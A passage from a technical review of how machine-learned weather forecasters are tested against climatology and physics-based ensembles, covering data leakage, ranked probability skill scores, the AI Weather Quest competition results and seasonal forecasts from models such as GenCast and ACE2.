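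The test also assumes that the months are independent. They probably aren't, because slow changes in the ocean and persistent model errors can favour one version for many months in a row. If the winner in one month has a correlation of c with the winner in the next, and the correlation fades geometrically, the variance of the count grows by a factor of about (1 + c)/(1 − c). On that assumption, both results would still pass with moderate dependence, up to a c of about 0.4 for rainfall and about 0.67 for temperature.

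A record of 109 wins in 117 months is so lopsided that it points to a persistent local error in the mean-only version, such as a bias, more than to better prediction of month-to-month changes. DelSole and Tippett argue that such a result is still useful, because a forecaster that has been winning steadily will probably keep winning. They tried several corrections for dependence over time and rejected them, partly because forecast errors remained correlated even after 12 months. They advise running the plain test and stating clearly that it assumes independent coin flips.

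### When the test years leak into the forecast

No significance test can detect leakage, which is the use of information from the test period that a real forecaster would not have had. Debiasing is a common source of leakage. *Standard assessments of climate forecast skill can be misleading* (Risbey, Squire and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of correcting forecasts of sea temperature in the tropical Pacific for 1999 to 2016. The "fair" method measured each model's anomalies from its average forecast in 1982–1998. The "unfair" method measured them from its average forecast in the test years.

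For some models, the unfair six-month forecast was closer to the outcome than the fair one about 80 percent of the time. Two models from the US Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory ranked among the most skilful with the unfair method and among the least skilful with the fair one. Some models' biases had changed between the two periods. One model's fair anomalies were about 1 °C too warm on average, twice the threshold for an El Niño.

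Leaving out the year being predicted is not enough to prevent this. Risbey and colleagues removed windows of up to seven years around each forecast, and the results hardly changed, because the remaining test years still showed the new bias. A fair correction can still use recent data, though. Forecasts did better when the researchers updated the average with every earlier forecast, as a real centre could.

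Choosing a model by its test score is another form of leakage. If ten unrelated forecasters with no skill were tested on 21 winters, the best would have a correlation of about 0.34 on average, and there is a 40 percent chance that at least one would pass the 5 percent significance test. Orlova and colleagues avoided this by using the validation months to choose which models to stack.

The same problem arises when researchers choose a model's predictors. Mason warns that researchers who test a model by leaving out some years at a time must choose the predictors again at each step, using only the remaining years. Otherwise the omitted years influence the choice. The danger grows with the number of candidate predictors, which is often very large in seasonal forecasting.

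### Testing on years the model has seen

GenCast's training data ran to the end of 2018, so 15 of the 21 winters in the test by Antonio and colleagues began in years covered by that data. The researchers included these winters to make the test longer and cover a wider range of conditions. They argue that the earlier winters still count as new cases, because GenCast was trained to predict 12 hours ahead, and running it for four months produces input states that were not in its training data.

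This is a reasonable argument against simple memorisation. After a few weeks, the simulated weather bears little resemblance to the real weather on the same dates, so the model cannot simply be reproducing a winter from its training data. But GenCast also receives a map of sea temperatures at every step, and the pattern of anomalies differs from year to year. A model that had learned which weather accompanied a particular winter's pattern could produce similar weather again when given that pattern. Nobody has shown that GenCast does this, but the test cannot rule it out.

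The sea temperatures also contained a smaller leak of later data. Antonio and colleagues added each November's anomalies to an average for 1979–2018, which nobody could have calculated in 2004.

The obvious check is to score only the six winters from 2019 onwards, but with six cases a correlation would have to reach 0.73 to be significant. Mason points out that physics-based models can also fit particular years, since their developers tune them to past observations. That tuning involves far fewer adjustable numbers than a neural network has, so there is less room for this to happen.

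ECMWF held out only five years, 2007 to 2011, to test AIFS-SUBS. Tests at this range typically cover around 20 years. Holding out more years would have made the test more precise but left less data for training. The researchers chose these five partly because they included a strong La Niña, an El Niño and several sudden stratospheric warmings, which are abrupt disruptions of the winds high above the Arctic that can affect surface weather for weeks. These events make the period informative, but forecasts may look better in it than in quieter years.

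Even so, it contained only four of these warmings, which the researchers consider too few for robust conclusions about their effects at the surface. They also acknowledge that the model trained on years from both sides of the gap, so it could have learned about the climate and its trend from later data that a forecaster in 2007 would not have had.

Only forecasts issued before the outcome remove this problem completely. ECMWF entered a version of AIFS-SUBS in the AI Weather Quest, a competition with weekly forecasts. Its analysis covers 29 weeks, from mid-August 2025 to mid-February 2026. The model could not have learned from any of those outcomes, but the period includes most of a single northern winter. ECMWF said in its December 2026 announcement of the model that one year of forecasts is not enough to assess it fully.

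Researchers could test a model on more years by training several copies, leaving a different five-year block out of each copy's training data and scoring the copy only on that block. Ten copies would cover 1979 to 2024. The main training stage of AIFS-SUBS took about four days on 16 graphics processors, so repeating it ten times would take about 40 days on the same hardware. Most copies would still train on years after their test block, but never on the winters used to score them.

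## Do current learned forecasters beat both baselines?

At three and four weeks ahead, a few learned forecasters now beat both climatology and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in real time. The most consistent one corrects that ensemble's forecasts, so it depends on the physics-based model. There is less evidence for forecasts months ahead, because the main tests of learned weather models measure correlation, which does not show whether a forecast has a smaller squared error than climatology.

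### A squared-error score for probabilities

Recent subseasonal tests usually score probabilities with the ranked probability skill score (RPSS). The most widely used version divides outcomes into five equally common categories, or quintiles, using thresholds from past weeks. The forecaster gives each category a probability, and climatology gives each one 20 percent.

The score compares cumulative probabilities. ECMWF's *Evaluation System*, the scoring rules for its forecasting competition, gives the formula

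RPSS = 1 − Σ (Y − O)² / Σ (P − O)²

where Y is the forecast probability that the outcome falls in a given category or a lower one, P is climatology's probability of the same thing, and O is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. The sums run over the categories and over all places and weeks.

Suppose a forecaster expects a warm week and gives the five categories, from coldest to warmest, probabilities of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 percent.

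| Outcome | Forecast's squared error | Climatology's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Coldest fifth | 1.77 | 1.20 |
| Second | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Middle | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Fourth | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Warmest fifth | 0.77 | 1.20 |

If the forecast probabilities are right, the forecast's average error over many such weeks is 0.735 and climatology's is 0.80, so the RPSS is 0.08, which is high for real forecasts three weeks ahead.

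Like R-squared, RPSS is one minus a ratio of squared errors, and a negative score means the forecast did worse than the reference. Its reference is a climatology that was available in advance, so it is closer to skill against climatology than to R-squared against the test-period mean. It is computed from the whole set of probabilities, so a forecaster who is right on average but overconfident loses points. However, it doesn't depend on how far an outcome lies beyond the outermost threshold, so a week 8 °C above normal counts the same as one that barely reaches the warmest fifth. This limits how much a single miss can lower the score, and a quintile forecast can never score below −4.

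RPSS values look small next to R-squared. For normally distributed anomalies and correct probabilities, the two are related as follows:

| Correlation | R² | RPSS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.23 |

### Three details that change an RPSS

Studies that report RPSS differ in how they calculate it. ECMWF's competition adds up the errors over a whole season before dividing. *SimCast-S2S* (2026), which describes a learned rainfall model, calculates a score for each forecast sample and then averages the scores. Averaging the scores gives more weight to near-normal weeks, as it does with squared error. In the example above, averaging the scores of single forecasts at one place would give 0.04 instead of 0.08. The effect is weaker when each sample covers a whole map.

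Warming can also add to the score. The competition's thresholds come from the previous 20 years, so they reflect the climate of about a decade ago. If temperatures rise by 0.3 °C per decade and weekly temperature has a standard deviation of 1 °C, as it might in parts of the tropics, a forecaster who knew only the current average would score about 0.05. With a standard deviation of 2 °C, the same forecaster would score only about 0.01. *S2S-JEPA* (2026), a test of another learned model, removes a linear trend from both forecast and observed temperatures so that warming doesn't count as skill.

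The third detail is ensemble size. Forecasters often get their probabilities by counting members in each category, and a small ensemble gives noisy counts. If a reliable ensemble with unlimited members would score S, one with M members can expect

S − (1 − S)/M

With S at 0.06, an ensemble of 51 members scores 0.04 and an ensemble of eight scores −0.06. *QuantWeather* (2026) presents a learned rainfall model that, with eight members, beat 51-member ensembles from both ECMWF and FuXi-S2S, an earlier learned model. When cut to eight members, the other two mostly had negative scores. The formula predicts this even for a good ensemble, so the comparison with 51 members is more useful. "Fair" versions of RPSS, like the one in *S2S-JEPA*, remove the penalty for having few members.

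### The AI Weather Quest

Since August 2025, ECMWF has run the AI Weather Quest, in which teams submit global forecasts every week before anyone knows the outcome. They give quintile probabilities for average temperature, total rainfall and average sea-level pressure in two target weeks, days 19–25 and days 26–32. ECMWF scores temperature and rainfall over land only, and excludes very dry places when scoring rainfall. It checks the forecasts against an early release of ERA5, its reconstruction of past weather.

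The main ranking averages the scores for the three variables over a 13-week season. A team qualifies only if it submits forecasts from the same model every week. ECMWF also scores the physics-based models of six forecast centres and a combination of all six. It takes the thresholds for these from each model's own hindcasts, which removes constant biases.

| Season | Teams | Teams eligible for the ranking | Above climatology in both target weeks |
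|---|---|---|---|
| September–November 2025 | 35 | 13 | 5 |
| December 2025–February 2026 | 37 | 18 | 7 |

*AI Weather Quest at mid-year* (Loegel, Talib and colleagues, 2026) reports the participation figures, and *The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) reports the number of teams that beat climatology. By these figures, most eligible teams scored worse than a forecast that gives every outcome a 20 percent chance. The seven winter teams that beat it were MicroEnsemble, LP, AIFS, CMAandFDU, UWAtmos, CLiMA and the anonymous scienceAI, according to ECMWF's *DJF Period evaluation completed* (2026).

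The number of successful teams rose from five to seven, but the number of eligible teams rose too, so the successful share hardly changed, from 38 to 39 percent. Talib and colleagues take the rise, along with better scores among lower-ranked teams, as a sign that teams were improving their systems. However, when an adviser later asked whether the gains came from new teams or better models, ECMWF counted the models with positive scores in each week of the first year. ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) attributes much of the increase to new models, while the number of established models with positive scores stayed fairly stable.

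ECMWF (2026) reports that more teams and models scored above climatology over successive periods, continuing the trend through the later seasons of 2026. Some of this may reflect easier conditions, since the August analysis also found particularly strong skill during the current El Niño–Southern Oscillation event and recent heatwaves outside the tropics. ECMWF's *Awards Webinars* lists CMAandFDU, SBUHybrid and IgnisNeuralis42 as the top scorers presenting for March to May 2026. MicroEnsemble, which had led both earlier seasons, was not among them, but it returned for the annual awards in September with CMAandFDU and CLINT.

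Talib and colleagues compared the best model of each type with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over the first two seasons, using a paired test on the weekly scores. MicroDuet, a MicroEnsemble model that corrects ECMWF's forecasts, was significantly better than ECMWF's ensemble for all three variables in both target weeks. The best purely data-driven model and the best hybrid, which learns from both physics-based forecasts and past observations, showed few significant gains except on rainfall.

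### Probabilistic bias correction

MicroDuet uses probabilistic bias correction, the method from Guan and colleagues that corrects a model's recurring errors and blends in recent weather. Because the method works on probabilities, it can correct a forecast's spread as well as its centre. It takes little enough compute to retrain every day on the data available by then.

In tests on 2016 to 2024, Guan and colleagues compared the new correction with both the raw ECMWF ensemble and the version that ECMWF debiases with hindcasts. For temperature, the raw ensemble scored below zero and the debiased one scored 0.07 to 0.10. The correction raised the debiased score by 26 to 37 percent for temperature and 16 to 32 percent for pressure. It improved forecasts in 91 to 92 percent of places for temperature and 98 percent for rainfall, so the gains were not limited to a few easy regions.

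Most of the improvement over the debiased ensemble came from the component that uses recent weather. By itself, that component significantly beat the debiased ensemble on every target except pressure in week 4. The component that only corrects recurring errors added less.

The method also improves forecasts that a neural network has already corrected. PoET, a neural network that adjusts all members of ECMWF's ensemble together, had a rainfall score of 0.03 to 0.04 in 2024, and the method raised it by 68 to 98 percent. For temperature, where PoET scored 0.16 to 0.19, the method raised the score by only 5 to 7 percent. MicroDuet combines the corrected ECMWF and corrected PoET forecasts.

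In the autumn 2025 season of the Quest, MicroDuet came first for every variable in both target weeks. For rainfall, the debiased models of all six forecast centres did worse than climatology. Their combination scored above zero, but MicroDuet scored 0.06 to 0.07, twice as high in week 3 and three times as high in week 4. By the conversion above, that corresponds to a correlation of about a third. Two of the paper's authors work at ECMWF, which runs the competition, but ECMWF publishes the submitted forecasts and the scoring code, so others can check the result.

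In winter, MicroDuet again led the overall ranking in both target weeks and was the only model to beat the six-centre combination on all three variables. The evidence that MicroDuet beats both baselines is among the strongest for any learned forecaster, because the forecasts were made in real time, the physics-based reference was debiased, and climatology scored zero.

The evidence on floods is weaker. Guan and colleagues scored forecasts of very heavy rain around floods recorded from 2016 to 2026. The raw ECMWF ensemble scored 0.04 to 0.06, the correction raised that by 76 to 92 percent, and ordinary debiasing lowered it to nearly zero. Because the test includes only weeks and regions with a flood, it favours any forecast biased towards rain (the forecaster's dilemma again). The paper's worldwide scores for extremes avoid this problem because they include every week. For unusually high temperatures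 three weeks ahead, the correction improved on the debiased ensemble's score of 0.07 by 51 percent.

### A weak baseline for rainfall

Debiasing usually makes the physics-based ensemble harder to beat, but it seems to make it easier to beat for subseasonal rainfall. Guan and colleagues found that the raw ECMWF ensemble had a rainfall score of 0.023 in 2016–2024, while the debiased version scored close to zero.

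A much simpler entry in the Quest shows the same effect. LPM, by Lu Peng of the Jiangsu Climate Center, blends two sets of probabilities from ECMWF's ensemble. One uses thresholds from the model's hindcasts, and the other uses thresholds from observed weather. For temperature and pressure, the second set also subtracts the model's average error over the past few weeks. For rainfall it makes no correction at all. ECMWF's *DJF Awards Webinar* includes Lu's scores for the winter of 2025/26:

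| Variable | LPM, days 19–25 | ECMWF, days 19–25 | LPM, days 26–32 | ECMWF, days 26–32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 | 0.036 |
| Pressure | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| Rainfall | 0.065 | 0.013 | 0.046 | −0.005 |

LPM involves no training, yet the LP team ranked second among all teams in the first target week and third in the second week. Its biggest advantage was on rainfall, where the observed thresholds did significantly better than the hindcast thresholds and the blend did better than either.

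Rainfall is the only variable on which the data-driven models clearly beat ECMWF's ensemble, but changing the thresholds greatly improves that ensemble's rainfall forecasts. A data-driven rainfall forecaster should therefore also have to beat something like LPM. MicroDuet beat LPM in the overall winter ranking, though that ranking combines all three variables.

### AIFS-SUBS

AIFS-SUBS, which ECMWF released in December 2026, generates its own ensemble without using a physics-based forecast. According to ECMWF, it matches the probabilistic skill of the physics-based ensemble from week 2 to week 6 and has markedly smaller biases.

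The evidence for that claim comes from the held-out years 2007 to 2011. ECMWF ran ten members of each model and measured each model's anomalies from its own climatology, so constant biases did not affect the scores. It scored the forecasts with a fair version of the CRPS. In the northern hemisphere, the two models scored about the same for most variables from week 3 onwards. In the tropics, AIFS-SUBS did better in weeks 1 and 2, but its temperature forecasts were notably worse in weeks 5 and 6.

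The comparison between the two models is careful, but it leaves out climatology. A learned model could match the physics-based ensemble in week 6 and still do no better than climatology.

The Quest tests weeks 3 and 4 against climatology. ECMWF's entry was AIFS-SUBS-ERA5, a related model trained only on ERA5. It scored slightly better than the physics-based ensemble on average over the three variables and 29 weeks of real-time forecasts. The ensemble was best on temperature, the two were level on pressure, and AIFS-SUBS-ERA5 was significantly better on rainfall in week 3. In that week, AIFS-SUBS-ERA5 beat climatology across most of the world for all three variables. It failed mainly on temperature over the deep tropics and on rainfall over scattered land areas.

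Ensemble size could explain the narrow lead, so the lead doesn't show that individual AIFS-SUBS runs are better. ECMWF's paper gives 200 members for AIFS-SUBS-ERA5 and 51 for the physics-based ensemble. By the formula above, the extra members add about 0.014 to RPSS, about a third of the physics-based ensemble's average score of 0.044 for week 3 in winter. *S2S-JEPA* describes ECMWF's real-time ensemble as having 101 members, which would reduce the advantage to about 0.005. Users still benefit from the larger ensemble, which AIFS-SUBS can supply more easily because each run uses about 200 times less energy.

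The evidence for the released model's real-time skill is less direct. ECMWF fine-tuned the model to start from operational analyses, its routine estimates of the current weather. The matching version of those analyses became available only in May 2026, so ECMWF started the model from ERA5 for the Quest period, and it scored slightly below its sister model. Guan and colleagues found that AIFS-SUBS averaged an RPSS of 0.03 over all variables and both target weeks in 2025, slightly better than climatology, and that their correction doubled this score.

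According to Guan and colleagues, FuXi-S2S outperformed ECMWF's physics-based ensemble when its developers introduced it in 2024. In the Quest, which tested forecasts in real time, its advantage was limited to rainfall. It had the highest rainfall scores of the models in ECMWF's analysis, but its average over all three variables was significantly lower than that of AIFS-SUBS-ERA5, which was about level with the physics-based ensemble.

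AIFS-SUBS has a clearer advantage in the tropics. Its forecasts of the cloud and rain part of the Madden–Julian Oscillation kept a correlation with observations above 0.5 for 33 days, compared with 25 for the physics-based ensemble. Both models made the oscillation too weak, but AIFS-SUBS did so to a lesser degree.

### Forecasts months ahead

The best-known learned seasonal forecasters are weather models that researchers run for a whole winter. Kent and colleagues (2025), in *Skilful global seasonal predictions from a machine learning weather model trained on reanalysis data*, did this with ACE2, which runs in six-hour steps. They held the sea-temperature and sea-ice anomalies of 1 November fixed, as a real forecaster would have to, and predicted the 23 winters from 1993/94 to 2015/16. They compared the results with GloSea, the UK Met Office's physics-based seasonal system.

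The two models were skilful in similar parts of the world. ACE2's forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation had a correlation of 0.47 with observations. ACE2 also showed the signal-to-noise paradox.

ACE2 failed on the winter of 2009/10, when the oscillation was extremely negative and northern Europe was unusually cold. Kent and colleagues suggest that the model may perform poorly on extreme seasons outside the range of its training data. One winter is not enough to establish that, but the failure matters because extreme winters contribute heavily to squared error.

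The ACE2 study and the 21-winter test of GenCast against SEAS5 both relied mainly on correlation, which is unaffected by bias or amplitude error. Neither study therefore needed to debias its physics-based reference, but any such errors in the learned models don't affect their scores either.

We can use Murphy's decomposition of R-squared to calculate, from each correlation, the highest R-squared a forecast can reach and how much an unbiased forecast can vary before it does worse than the observed average.

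| Forecast | Correlation | Highest possible R² | Amplitude ratio must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast, winter temperature, northern extratropics | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| SEAS5, same target | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| GenCast, North Atlantic Oscillation | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| SEAS5, same target | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| ACE2, North Atlantic Oscillation | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.94 |

Even a correlation of 0.62, far higher than any of these, would limit R-squared to 0.38. Bias lowers the score further. If the amplitude is perfect, a constant error equal to the correlation times the standard deviation of the outcomes reduces R-squared to zero. For GenCast's temperature forecasts, that error is a quarter of a standard deviation.

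The upper limits on R-squared are also uncertain because the tests are short. With 23 winters, the 95 percent interval for ACE2's correlation is about 0.07 to 0.74, so its limit could be anywhere from nearly 0 to about 0.55.

Navarra and Navarra (2025) designed DeepSeasons to predict anomalies of time averages directly, without simulating the weather in between. They report skill similar to or better than that of physics-based models, with much less computation. As with the other claims of parity, how much this shows depends on how far the physics-based models themselves beat climatology. In the northern extratropics, where SEAS5 could remove at most 8 percent of the squared error in winter temperature, a learned model could match SEAS5 and still barely improve on the historical average.

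### Which claims of parity would hold?

| Learned forecaster | Physics-based reference | Treatment of bias | Score | Result against climatology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroDuet, weeks 3–4 | ECMWF and a six-centre combination | References debiased | RPSS | Better |
| AIFS-SUBS-ERA5, weeks 3–4 | ECMWF | Both models debiased | RPSS | Better on average |
| AIFS-SUBS, weeks 2–6 | ECMWF | Both models debiased | Fair CRPS | Not part of that test |
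| ACE2, winter | GloSea | Correlation ignores constant bias | Correlation | Correlation cannot show it |
| GenCast, winter | SEAS5 | Correlation ignores constant bias | Correlation | Correlation cannot show it |

The claims for weeks 3 and 4 come from a squared-error comparison with climatology, though on probabilities instead of single values. A calibrated forecast with a positive RPSS should usually also have a mean with a lower MSE than climatology. The conversion suggests a modest improvement of around 5 percent for AIFS-SUBS and 10 percent for MicroDuet's rainfall.

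Among the seasonal forecasts, ACE2's forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation are the most likely to beat climatology. Excessive variation alone would make their ensemble mean worse than climatology only if its amplitude ratio exceeded 0.94, and ensemble means rarely vary that much. GenCast's temperature forecasts have a smaller margin. In a reliable ensemble with a correlation of 0.25, the mean needs more than seven members to beat climatology, and even a small bias could cancel the gain.

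Researchers could settle both cases with existing forecasts. They would correct each model's bias and amplitude using only earlier winters, then compare its MSE with that of a climatology from the same years. Applying the same correction to the physics-based ensemble would show whether the two models still perform equally well when compared with climatology.
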